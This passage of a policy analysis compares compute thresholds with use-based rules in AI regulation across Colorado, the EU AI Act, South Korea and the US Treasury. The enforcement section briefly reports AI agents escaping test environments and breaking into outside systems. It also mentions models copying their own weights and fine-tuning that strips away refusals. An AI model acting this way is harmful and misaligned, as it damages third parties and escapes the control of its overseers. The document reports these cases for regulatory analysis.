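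Colorado's 2024 AI law never took effect. CFO Dive reported that officials including Governor Jared Polis wanted to revisit it because they worried about innovation and competition. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, arguing among other things that "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague. On 27 April a federal court temporarily barred enforcement while the case continued (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The order did not decide whether the law was too vague. Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May, about six weeks before the 2024 law was due to start on 30 June. The replacement had passed the state senate 34 to 1 and the house 57 to 6.

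Colorado's new law drops the term "high-risk AI system". The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), defines the technology as anything that processes personal data and uses computation to produce output that helps someone make a decision about an individual. The law covers this technology, regardless of how it was trained, when it materially influences a person's access to, eligibility for or pay in education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services.

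If the retailer used B's tool in Colorado, B would have to give it documentation on the tool's intended uses, types of training data and known limitations. The retailer would have to tell applicants about the tool, and would then have 30 days to give a rejected applicant a plain description of the tool's role. The applicant could correct wrong personal data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision. These duties start on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that xAI's lawsuit could delay them. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before taking the company to court.

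Colorado changed the duties much more than the scope. The law still applies to important decisions about people, but companies no longer have to look for bias in advance. Applicants learn more about what happened to them, and existing discrimination law covers the rest. In effect, Colorado moved from something like the EU's version of regulating use towards a16z's. California similarly kept SB 1047's compute threshold but enacted lighter duties. The history of the 2024 law is therefore poor evidence against classifying AI by application, but it does suggest that a broad duty to prevent discrimination is hard to defend politically, even when the law's scope is fairly uncontroversial.

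### Systems with no single purpose

Classifying AI by intended purpose works well for a tool that ranks job applicants but badly for a general chat assistant, whose maker may intend it for almost anything. The retailer could cancel its contract with B and paste CVs into such an assistant instead.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for nearly everything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows the system sorting CVs. This closes an obvious loophole, but it means that two identical assistants can have different legal status because one company was more careful with its marketing. That is a strange result for a law meant to regulate according to harm, though it gives providers a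 reason to steer customers away from sensitive uses.

If the assistant's maker has clearly excluded hiring and the retailer uses it for hiring anyway, the retailer takes on the provider's duties. Article 25 applies this rule to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The retailer would then need technical documentation for software it didn't build. The 2026 amendments require the original provider to help with information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A provider that clearly excludes high-risk uses can therefore keep its assistant out of the high-risk category and also avoid the duty to help. This leaves the retailer responsible, although it knows less about the model than the provider does. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may reduce this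 problem.

Colorado's approach is simpler in the retailer's case because its test is whether the technology materially influences a decision. The retailer would owe applicants the same notice and review whichever tool it used.

### Users who ignore the stated purpose

Criminals can ignore a provider's instructions for using an AI system. The AI Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so the risk of misuse doesn't by itself put a system in Annex III. Supporters of use-based rules reply that fraud is illegal with or without AI, and that defences such as email filters work regardless of who or what wrote the message. This is a reasonable answer for common crimes, where the police can catch some offenders and courts can compensate victims. It is much weaker for the catastrophes that the state frontier laws target, because punishing someone after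 a mass-casualty attack is too late to prevent the deaths.

For one kind of misuse, the EU has already decided to regulate AI systems by what they can do as well as by their intended purpose. From 2 December 2026, the amended AI Act bans AI systems that produce sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to a provider whose system has that purpose. It also applies if the system's design or capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider hasn't put reasonable safeguards in place.

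Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model can't determine whether the person in a picture has consented. The regulation's preamble calls for systems meant to produce intimate images to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. The system around the model would then supply the context the model lacks, which supports their view that the model alone can't settle the matter. But the duty still falls on the provider before any particular misuse has happened.

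### Harm that comes before any application

Some dangers arise before a model has any application. A thief might copy its weights during training, or the developer's staff might use it in dangerous research. The AI Act's rules for systems apply once a provider places a system on the market or puts it into service, and AI research is not among the Annex III uses. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) criticizes many policy proposals for failing to confront what it takes to create powerful AI safely. The state frontier laws do address this period. Besides the summaries of internal risks, for example, Illinois will require large developers to describe how they protect model weights.

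One reply is that use-based laws were never meant to address catastrophic risk. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a commentary from August 2026, assigns discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data to laws about how people use AI, such as Colorado's, and catastrophic risk to frontier laws. That division is sensible, but accepting it means giving up the claim that regulating use is enough.

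Supporters could instead treat the development of advanced AI as itself a high-risk use. The EU would need new legislation for that, because the Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas. Legislators would also have to define which development projects count. Tests of a model's capabilities usually come too late to decide that, so the definition would probably have to depend on the developer's size or the amount of training compute.

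## The case for combining the two, and the forms a combination can take

Supporters of use-based rules may therefore need a compute threshold too, just as supporters of compute thresholds may need other rules. Heim and Koessler's defence of compute thresholds, the fullest there is, also supports a hybrid regime, because it leaves bias in hiring and some of the dangerous models below the threshold to other rules.

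The main reason to combine the two tests is that they help regulators find different harms. A regulator can find biased hiring tools by working from a list of uses, while a compute threshold helps it identify the few companies whose models might help someone attack a power grid, a use that companies won't advertise.

### What combining does to the errors

The two tests also fail for different reasons. A compute threshold starts to miss capable models when training methods improve, and a list of uses has gaps when people invent new uses or ignore a system's stated purpose. These causes are largely unrelated, so one test will often catch what the other misses.

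Suppose, for illustration, that each test misses 30 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly covers 10 per cent of harmless ones, and that the two tests make mistakes independently. A law that covers any model meeting either test would miss only 9 per cent of the dangerous models (0.3 × 0.3) but wrongly cover 19 per cent of the harmless ones (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). A law that covers only models meeting both tests would wrongly cover just 1 per cent of the harmless models but miss 51 per cent of the dangerous ones.

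Combining the tests isn't an improvement in itself, because it reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Which trade is better depends on how burdensome the duty is. A law that applies only when a model meets both tests is also easier to evade than one that applies when it meets either, because a developer can escape it by failing one test instead of both, for instance by rewording the model's stated purpose.

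The assumption that the mistakes are unrelated is optimistic. For example, both tests miss the small attack-planning model in the first section's table. If most dangerous models were like that, a law that applied when either test was met would miss nearly as many as a compute threshold or a list of uses alone.

### Five forms

Hybrid regimes differ in how they connect the two tests:

- A layered regime has separate rules for models and for uses, each with its own duties.
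- A field-adjusted threshold is a compute threshold that is lower for models in one field. The 2023 order did this for models trained mainly on biological sequences.
- A joint test applies only to AI that has both high training compute and a listed purpose.
- An either-or test applies the same kind of restriction to AI that has high training compute or a listed purpose.
- A presumption with designation joins a rebuttable presumption above a compute threshold to a regulator's power to add models below it, as the EU does for general-purpose models.

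A layered regime and an either-or test can cover the same AI systems, but only the layered regime can fit the duties to the harm. It might require the maker of a hiring tool to check for bias and the developer of a very large model to protect its weights from theft. An either-or test imposes the same duties on both, which makes the law simpler.

A presumption with designation is a hybrid only if the regulator may consider something besides compute when adding models. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests, to catch the most capable models, or with the number of users, to catch the most widely used ones. A regulator deciding whether to add a model already in use could have both its test results and its number of users.

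### South Korea's layered law

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, one day after the president signed the decree (Digital Policy Alert, *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*). The law covers three areas: "high-impact" AI, safety for high-performance AI, and transparency for generative AI (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*).

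The layer based on use covers high-impact AI, which Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a South Korean law firm's guide, defines as AI that may significantly affect or endanger people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights in specific areas such as recruitment and loan screening. If company B sold its applicant-ranking tool in South Korea, it would first have to review whether the tool was high-impact, and it could ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to decide. If the tool was high-impact, company B would have to tell users about the AI in advance, prepare plans for managing risks and explaining results, publish the main points of those plans, protect users, put named people in charge of supervising the system, and keep records for five years.

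The Korean law regulates businesses that provide AI products or services, not those that merely receive them. The retailer that uses B's tool would have duties in the EU and Colorado, but probably none under the Korean act. This makes the law simpler but leaves out the company that makes the hiring decisions.

The other layer concerns what Shin & Kim call large-scale AI. A system qualifies only if its training took at least 10^26 FLOP, it uses cutting-edge technology, and it is likely to have a broad and significant effect on fundamental rights. The provider must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a risk-management system, and send the results to the ministry. South Korea thus uses a test with several joint conditions inside a layered regime. The last two conditions narrow the law's scope but make it less certain, because developers must judge a system's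 effect on people's rights as well as calculate its training compute.

The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, likewise tells companies to treat the duties for high-impact and large-scale AI separately. It also describes a test based on the provider's size. A foreign provider without an office in South Korea must appoint a local representative if it had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year, AI revenue of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million), or an average of a million daily users in the country.

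South Korea's penalties are light, with a largest fine of 30 million won (about $20,000) in Shin & Kim's summary, compared with up to $1 million for a first violation in New York or Illinois. The ministry has also promised to hold off on most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in serious cases such as deaths or human rights violations. South Korea's law is therefore an example of how to write a layered law, but there is little evidence yet of how well such a law works.

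### The senators' joint test

In a letter of 16 April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a framework for federal oversight of "extreme risks" from AI, by which they meant its use to develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons (U.S. Senate, 2024). The letter was meant to start a discussion and was not a bill, but it defines a frontier model with an unusually clear joint test.

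A model had to meet two conditions. Its training must have taken more than 10^26 operations, and it had to be either a broadly capable general-purpose model or one intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. A regulator would have reconsidered the 10^26 figure regularly.

The duties were much heavier than those in today's state laws. Developers would have had to notify the regulator before starting a training run, build in safeguards against the four risks, and meet cybersecurity standards. They would then have needed a licence to release the model. Its terms would have limited how widely they could share the model, perhaps allowing open release if the risk was low and restricting access to vetted customers if it was higher. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing hardware would have had to vet their customers and report big purchases.

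A joint test makes sense for duties like these, because requiring a licence for a harmless model is a serious mistake. But the second condition would exclude fewer models than it seems to, because nearly every model trained with that much compute is likely to be general-purpose, and the framework covers all of those. The condition would mainly exclude very large specialised models in other fields, such as weather forecasting.

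The list of sensitive fields has the opposite problem. It names bioengineering, but a bioengineering model would still need more than 10^26 operations to qualify. A protein model trained with 6 × 10^23 FLOP would need about 170 times as much compute. A joint test therefore leaves out small models even in the dangerous fields it names. Covering them would require a lower threshold for those fields or a rule that doesn't depend on compute.

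### The Treasury's either-or test

The US Treasury restricts American investment in Chinese companies that develop certain technologies, including AI. The rule is a national security measure, not a safety law, and it places duties on the investor. But it is one of the few rules in force that combine a list of end uses with compute thresholds, and it has a separate threshold for biological data.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) have applied since 2 January 2025. They prohibit some investments and require investors to notify the Treasury of others. Pillsbury's *Prohibited and Notifiable Transactions*, a law firm's summary, gives the tests for a prohibition. An American may not make a covered investment in a Chinese company that develops any of the following:

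- an AI system designed exclusively or intended for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use;
- an AI system trained with more than 10^25 operations;
- an AI system trained with more than 10^24 operations "using primarily biological sequence data".

If none of these applies, the investor must still notify the Treasury when the company develops a system trained with more than 10^23 operations. The investor must also do so when the company intends the system for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into computer systems) or controlling robots, and for some other systems designed for military or surveillance use. The requirement doesn't cover companies that only customise someone else's model for their own non-commercial use, unless that use is one of the more sensitive ones.

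The Treasury's rules and the 2023 order treat biological models more similarly than their thresholds suggest. The Treasury's biological threshold is ten times lower than its general one, whereas the order's was a thousand times lower. But the order required only reporting for biological models above 10^23 operations, and an investor must notify the Treasury of any model above the same figure, whatever its training data. It is reasonable for the Treasury's biological threshold to be higher, at 10^24, because it triggers a ban.

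Investors can't avoid the rule by not asking questions. The Treasury treats them as knowing whatever they could have learned through "a reasonable and diligent inquiry", which can include questioning the company, seeking contractual assurances and checking public databases. An American fund may therefore have to find out from a Chinese start-up both how much compute it used to train a model and how it plans to use the model. Compute, unlike planned use, can be given as a number, but the fund still needs the start-up to disclose it honestly.

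In 2024 the Treasury expected about 318 notifications a year. It had received about 100 in roughly 21 months, including notifications of investments in computer chips as well as AI, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). That is less than a fifth of the expected rate. Investors may have avoided China, or the estimate may have been too high. Some investors also failed to report, and the Treasury's first penalty under the programme involved an unreported investment in a Chinese AI and robotics company, according to National Law Review's *Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Bans Biotech and Chinese AI*.

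### Four models under seven rules

The table below applies each form to four hypothetical models: a tool for ranking job applicants, a model for designing proteins, and two general-purpose models. The use-only rule covers hiring, lending and medical diagnosis, and neither general-purpose model is offered for those purposes. The Treasury row assumes Chinese developers and American investors.

| Rule | Applicant ranker (10^19 FLOP) | Protein model (6 × 10^23 FLOP) | General model (5 × 10^25 FLOP) | General model (2 × 10^26 FLOP) |
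|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only: above 10^26 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Use only: hiring, lending or medical diagnosis | Yes | No | No | No |
| Layered: the two rules above, side by side | Yes (use duties) | No | No | Yes (model duties) |
| Field-adjusted: above 10^26, or above 10^23 for biological models | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Joint: the senators' framework | No | No | No | Yes |
| Either-or: the Treasury's current rule | No | Yes (notification) | Yes (ban) | Yes (ban) |
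| Presumption above 10^26, with designation of general-purpose models below it | No | No | Only if the regulator adds it | Yes, unless the developer rebuts the presumption |

Most of these rules treat a dangerous model and a harmless one alike if they have the same training compute and purpose. They therefore risk exempting dangerous models and covering harmless ones.

The layered regime covers the applicant ranker in addition to what the compute threshold already covers. It does not cover models below the threshold that have no listed use, such as the protein model and the smaller general-purpose model. If someone built a hiring tool on the smaller general-purpose model, the use rule would cover the tool, but the model's developer would still have no duties under the compute rule.

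The field-adjusted threshold covers the protein model, but it would also cover a model of the same size that designed enzymes for washing powder. It is worthwhile only if being in the field reliably indicates danger at that level of compute. It also doesn't apply to other fields, so it would not cover a small model specialised in cyberattacks.

For these four models, the senators' joint test gives the same results as the compute threshold alone. But the compute threshold would cover a weather model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the joint test wouldn't. Without the clause on general-purpose models, the joint test would cover nothing in the table. Joint tests reduce over-inclusion but usually increase under-inclusion.

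The thresholds in a hybrid rule can matter more than its form. The Treasury's rule covers the most models mainly because its thresholds are low. With a single compute threshold of 10^26 and the same list of end uses, it would cover only the largest model. The protein model falls below the rule's separate biological threshold of 10^24 and is covered only because it exceeds the general threshold for notification.

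Presumption with designation is the only form in the table that can correct both errors case by case. But the regulator has to notice the smaller general-purpose model before adding it, and the developer may have had no duty to report it. How well designation works therefore depends on the regulator's other sources of information, such as its own tests, incident reports and outside researchers.

A legislature can use several forms at once. For example, a layered regime with a lower biological threshold and a power to designate general-purpose models could cover all four models in the table. It could also burden harmless versions of all four, and it would be much harder to run.

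### The costs of two tests

The most obvious drawback of combining the two is complexity. A company has to determine how much compute went into a model and what counts as its purpose, and the regulator needs staff who can check both. The U.S. Senate framework called for experts in biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear security as well as AI scientists and engineers. An agency that enforced only a compute threshold would probably need fewer kinds of specialists, at least until it had to judge test results.

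Another drawback is double regulation. Shin & Kim give the example of a company that develops generative AI and uses it to provide loan screening. In South Korea it counts as both a developer and a deployer, and as a provider of both generative and high-impact AI, so the duties of each category can apply to it together. If its system also met the conditions for large-scale AI, the company would need a risk-management plan for the loan service and a risk-management system for the large-scale AI.

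Some of this duplication is justified, because a check for unfair lending won't reveal whether a model can help with a cyberattack. But South Korea defines both layers partly by effects on fundamental rights, so it may require some of the same work twice. A law would have less overlap if its model layer dealt only with catastrophic risk. Legislators could also let one assessment count towards both layers where the risks are the same.

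Two tests are harder to keep up to date than one, and the Treasury's experience is discouraging. Its 2024 rule required it to reassess the 10^23 threshold periodically. Congress gave the investment programme a new legal basis in December 2025, in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. The act left decisions about compute thresholds and end-use tests to the Treasury, according to Hogan Lovells' *New outbound investment legislation in the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

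On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed to abolish both kinds of test for AI. The proposal would bar Americans from making covered investments in any Chinese company that develops an AI system, whatever its compute or purpose. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) quotes the Treasury as saying that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold" can currently distinguish advanced models and that end uses have become "more challenging to isolate". The National Law Review article attributes the compute problem partly to synthetic data (training data that AI produces) and new methods of improving models after their main training run. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) interprets the change as an admission that the technology is moving too fast for a single benchmark.

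The Treasury would also replace the biological threshold with a ban on investment across much of biotechnology, including drug development, gene sequencing and bioinformatics tools, mostly without technical limits. It acknowledges that this could harm public health and has asked for comments on narrowing the ban on investment in drug development.

The Treasury's experience is probably the strongest practical evidence against hybrid tests, since it had used both compute and purpose and lost confidence in both. The case for combining the two tests depends on their seldom failing at the same time, and here they did. But the Treasury can tolerate over-inclusion more easily than most regulators. If it wrongly blocks investment in a harmless Chinese company, the main losers are that company and some American investors, and the Treasury is trying to limit Chinese technology anyway. A domestic safety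 regulator that gave up on both tests would have to impose its duties on every AI developer in the country or find another way to choose among them.

The Treasury is accepting comments, including suggested alternatives, until 7 December 2026, and the act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. The existing rule stays in effect in the meantime, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026), so investors must still apply its compute thresholds and end-use tests.

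## How the EU AI Act joins use categories to compute thresholds

The EU has kept both of the tests that the US Treasury proposes to drop. Its AI Act bases its high-risk rules on intended purpose and has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, based mostly on training compute. Mondaq's legal commentary *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and the most powerful kind of general-purpose model to a jet engine. The engine maker can't check every aircraft that uses its engine, and the aircraft builder can't redo the engine maker's tests, so the Act gives each company its own duties and requires the model's developer to pass on what the others need to know.

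### The lower line: 10^23 FLOP

The Act doesn't say how to measure whether a model is general enough to count as general-purpose. The European Commission decided that nobody could write a precise list of the tasks such a model must perform, so its July 2025 guidelines use training compute and type of output as a proxy. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate either language (as text or speech) or images or video from text.

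To meet the criterion, a model must generate one of the listed outputs as well as exceed the compute threshold. A chess model trained with 10^24 FLOP falls outside it, as do protein models, because they generate none of those outputs. A model that meets both conditions is expected to be general-purpose, but it may not be. For example, a model that only transcribes speech generates text but isn't general-purpose, however much compute was used to train it. In exceptional cases, a model below the threshold can qualify if it is versatile enough.

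The Commission's consultation draft set the threshold at 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised it after deciding that several of the small models on its reference list were unrepresentative, because universities and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

A company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Companies that release a model under a free and open-source licence are usually exempt from the first two duties, but not the last two.

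### The upper line: 10^25 FLOP

The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer then goes through these steps:

1. It estimates the model's total compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is below the line, it keeps monitoring the total for as long as it develops the model.
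2. It notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line, or of learning that it will. The notice gives the compute to two significant figures and explains the estimate.
3. It may argue in the notice that the model should not count as a systemic-risk model.
4. Unless the Commission accepts that argument, it carries out the duties in Article 55.

Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. The Commission treats it as a serious incident if a model's weights are stolen or if the model copies them out of the developer's control. These duties also apply to open-source models.

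Developers count different computation toward each threshold. For the lower one, a developer counts only computation that directly updates the model's parameters. For the upper one, it must also count the computation used to generate private synthetic data, including samples it discarded. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP on the main run, 1 × 10^24 on fine-tuning and 1.5 × 10^24 on generating private training data. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, just over the upper threshold of 10^25. If the developer made that synthetic data public, it could leave out the computation used to generate it under the guidelines, and the total would fall to 9 × 10^24.

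Developers also don't have to count safety tests, failed experiments, or the training of a "parent" model used for distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. The exclusion of parent models is probably the most important, because a distilled model can get much of its ability from a parent trained with many times more compute and still stay well below 10^25 FLOP itself.

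### Rebuttal and designation

A developer that wants to rebut the presumption under Article 52 can submit benchmark results or, if the model isn't finished, forecasts of them. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. It will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a capable model safe. That seems right, because otherwise a developer could use its safeguards to escape the duty to maintain them. If the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the duties stop, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

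The legal standard for capability rises as the most advanced models improve, but the compute threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP until someone changes it. More models will therefore cross the threshold while remaining far from the frontier, and their developers should find it easier to rebut the presumption that these models have high-impact capabilities. This corrects some over-inclusion without new legislation, although each developer has to make its own case and comply in the meantime.

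The Commission can also designate a model below the line as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The criteria, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII*, include the model's size, training data, compute, types of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and reach. The Act presumes reach to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, gives reach and scaffolding (software around a model that helps it carry out longer tasks) as reasons why a model below the line might still pose systemic risk.

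The Commission could designate a fairly small model because thousands of businesses depend on it, even though no compute threshold would catch it. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. But Article 51 covers only general-purpose models, so the Commission can't use it to designate a specialised model, even a dangerous one.

### From the model to a hiring tool

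Suppose that company A trains its general-purpose model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and releases it in the EU in 2026, and that company B builds the retailer's applicant-ranking tool on it. The two layers then give the companies these duties:

| Company | What triggers the duties | Main duties | Apply from | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | General-purpose model (above 10^23 FLOP and generates text) | Documentation, information for B, copyright policy, summary of training content | 2 August 2025 | EU AI Office |
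| A | Presumed systemic risk (above 10^25 FLOP) | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model | 2 August 2025 | EU AI Office |
| B | Intended purpose: ranking applicants | Manage risks, check data, keep logs, make human oversight possible, write instructions | 2 December 2027 | National authority |
| Retailer | Uses a high-risk tool | Follow instructions, oversee the tool, tell applicants | 2 December 2027 | National authority |

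The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. If A sold its own hiring tool, it would have to meet B's duties as well as the model duties, and the AI Office would supervise both the tool and the model.

The Act connects the layers by requiring companies to share information. Under Article 53, A must give B documentation without waiting for B to ask. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this documentation covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, architecture and formats, how to integrate it, and the type, origin and selection of its data. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access the provider needs.

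This should help B write its own technical file, but B won't learn from it whether the model ranks women lower for shop jobs. Nothing on the list requires A to test for that, and A couldn't test B's tool properly anyway, because B's instructions and database affect the rankings. B has to run the test itself. If it finds a bias that comes from A's training, B can change its instructions, filter the results, fine-tune the model or find another supplier, but it can't make A retrain the model.

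If A doesn't hand over the documentation, B can complain to the AI Office, which set up a reporting channel for such companies in 2026. A national authority investigating B's tool can also ask the AI Office to request A's technical documentation. This is workable, but one complaint about a biased hiring tool could involve two companies and two regulators.

### When B becomes responsible for the model

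Companies like B often fine-tune a model on their own data. The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the modification must use more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

For A's model, a third is 10^25 FLOP. If B fine-tuned it on old hiring records with 10^21 FLOP, B would become the provider only if it used 10,000 times as much compute. If B didn't know A's figure and couldn't estimate it, the guidelines would instead use a third of the 10^25 threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, the replacement figure is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

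If B did exceed the threshold, its documentation, copyright policy and training summary would need to cover only its own changes. But because A's model has systemic risk, the modified version would be presumed to have it too, and B would have to notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties. The Commission expects few companies to reach the threshold for now.

Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The law firm Clifford Chance, in *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), interprets the guidelines as giving no such grace period to anyone else who significantly modifies one of those models after 2 August 2025, so the modifier could have to comply before the original developer does.

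### What the join closes and what it leaves open

The Act's rules for models cover some of the period before a model has any application. A developer must notify the Commission before or during training, protect the weights throughout the model's life, and address risks such as cyberattacks. The rules for high-risk uses still cover a hiring tool built on a model below both compute thresholds.

The Act does not cover every model before release, however, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. The guidelines treat internal use as placing a model on the market when that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A developer that kept a very capable model solely for its own research might still argue that the rules didn't apply.

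A's and B's duties overlap on risks to fundamental rights. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists these among the systemic risks that developers must address, along with loss of control and chemical, biological and nuclear risks. A might therefore study discrimination across all uses of its model while B studies it in hiring. Some duplication is useful because A can correct the model and B can see what happens to applicants.

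The problems are more serious when a duty falls on a company that can't carry it out. If A releases its model only outside the EU and clearly excludes the EU market, and B brings it into the EU as part of the hiring tool, B becomes the model's provider under the guidelines. B would then have to provide a summary of training content it may never have seen. Since the model is above 10^25 FLOP, B would also have to evaluate and reduce its systemic risks. B would probably choose a different model, which may be what the Commission wants.

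If A instead offers a smaller, open-source model without systemic risk, it doesn't have to prepare documentation for B. B can use the training summary and the public information about the model's architecture, capabilities and limits, but its duties for the hiring tool stay the same.

The one-third rule can also leave a model above the systemic-risk threshold with no company responsible for it at that level. If one company trains an open model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another trains it further with 2.5 × 10^24, the finished model has taken 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for the presumption of systemic risk. But the original developer stayed below the threshold, and the second company isn't a provider under the rule of thumb because it used only 31 per cent of the original compute. The same could happen to any model originally trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

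Compute is an even worse guide to the risk of changes that remove safeguards. Retraining an open model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes very little compute but can greatly increase the risk. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could decide in either case that the change was significant. But companies reading the guidelines would have had little warning, and the Commission says in its FAQ that most fine-tuning will not bring them under the rules.

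### Moving the lines

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators. It makes these changes through delegated acts, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a set period. The 10^23 line and the one-third rule are even easier to change, because they appear only in the Commission's guidelines.

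Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) recommended raising the upper threshold to 10^26 FLOP in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They argued that 10^25 would capture too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. They wanted the threshold to pick out roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models and to be reviewed twice a year. They also described an option to set it automatically at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, so a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would give a threshold of 5 × 10^25. These were outside experts' opinions, not the Commission's.

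They gave regulators' limited staff and society's growing ability to cope with AI as possible reasons to raise the threshold over time. They also asked whether the aim was to study the first models at each new scale or to cover every model with a given level of capability. The second aim requires lowering the threshold as algorithms improve.

The consolidated law of 27 July 2026, shown in the European Commission's *Article 51*, still has the 10^25 threshold, although that month's amendments changed much else in the Act. A practical argument for keeping it is that a small regulator might reasonably prefer a threshold that is too low to one that is too high, provided it can keep up with companies' notices. If the threshold is too low, developers of unremarkable models have to gather the evidence for a rebuttal, whereas if it is too high, the Commission has to find the dangerous models below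 it and make the case for designating each one.

### Enforcement in 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, require a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

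The powers took effect just after two serious incidents. In mid-July an agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quoted a Commission spokesman as saying the Commission was in close contact with both companies. Both incidents began in testing, which supports the decision to regulate models as well as their intended uses.

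The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, said that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55, and described the earlier supervision as very cooperative.

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of information requests. The Commission sent one, about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, to developers including some of the most advanced. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed training summaries nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the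 Commission was still reviewing replies in October. The requests did not imply that any company had broken the law.

Many developers rely on a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, X has signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed. Companies that have not signed must show compliance in another way and can expect more questions from the AI Office.

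Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, so outsiders should be able to see the effect of designations and successful rebuttals. It is harder to find out whether A gives B enough information to make a hiring tool comply, because B has no high-risk duties until December 2027.

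## The US order of 2023 and its lower threshold for biological models

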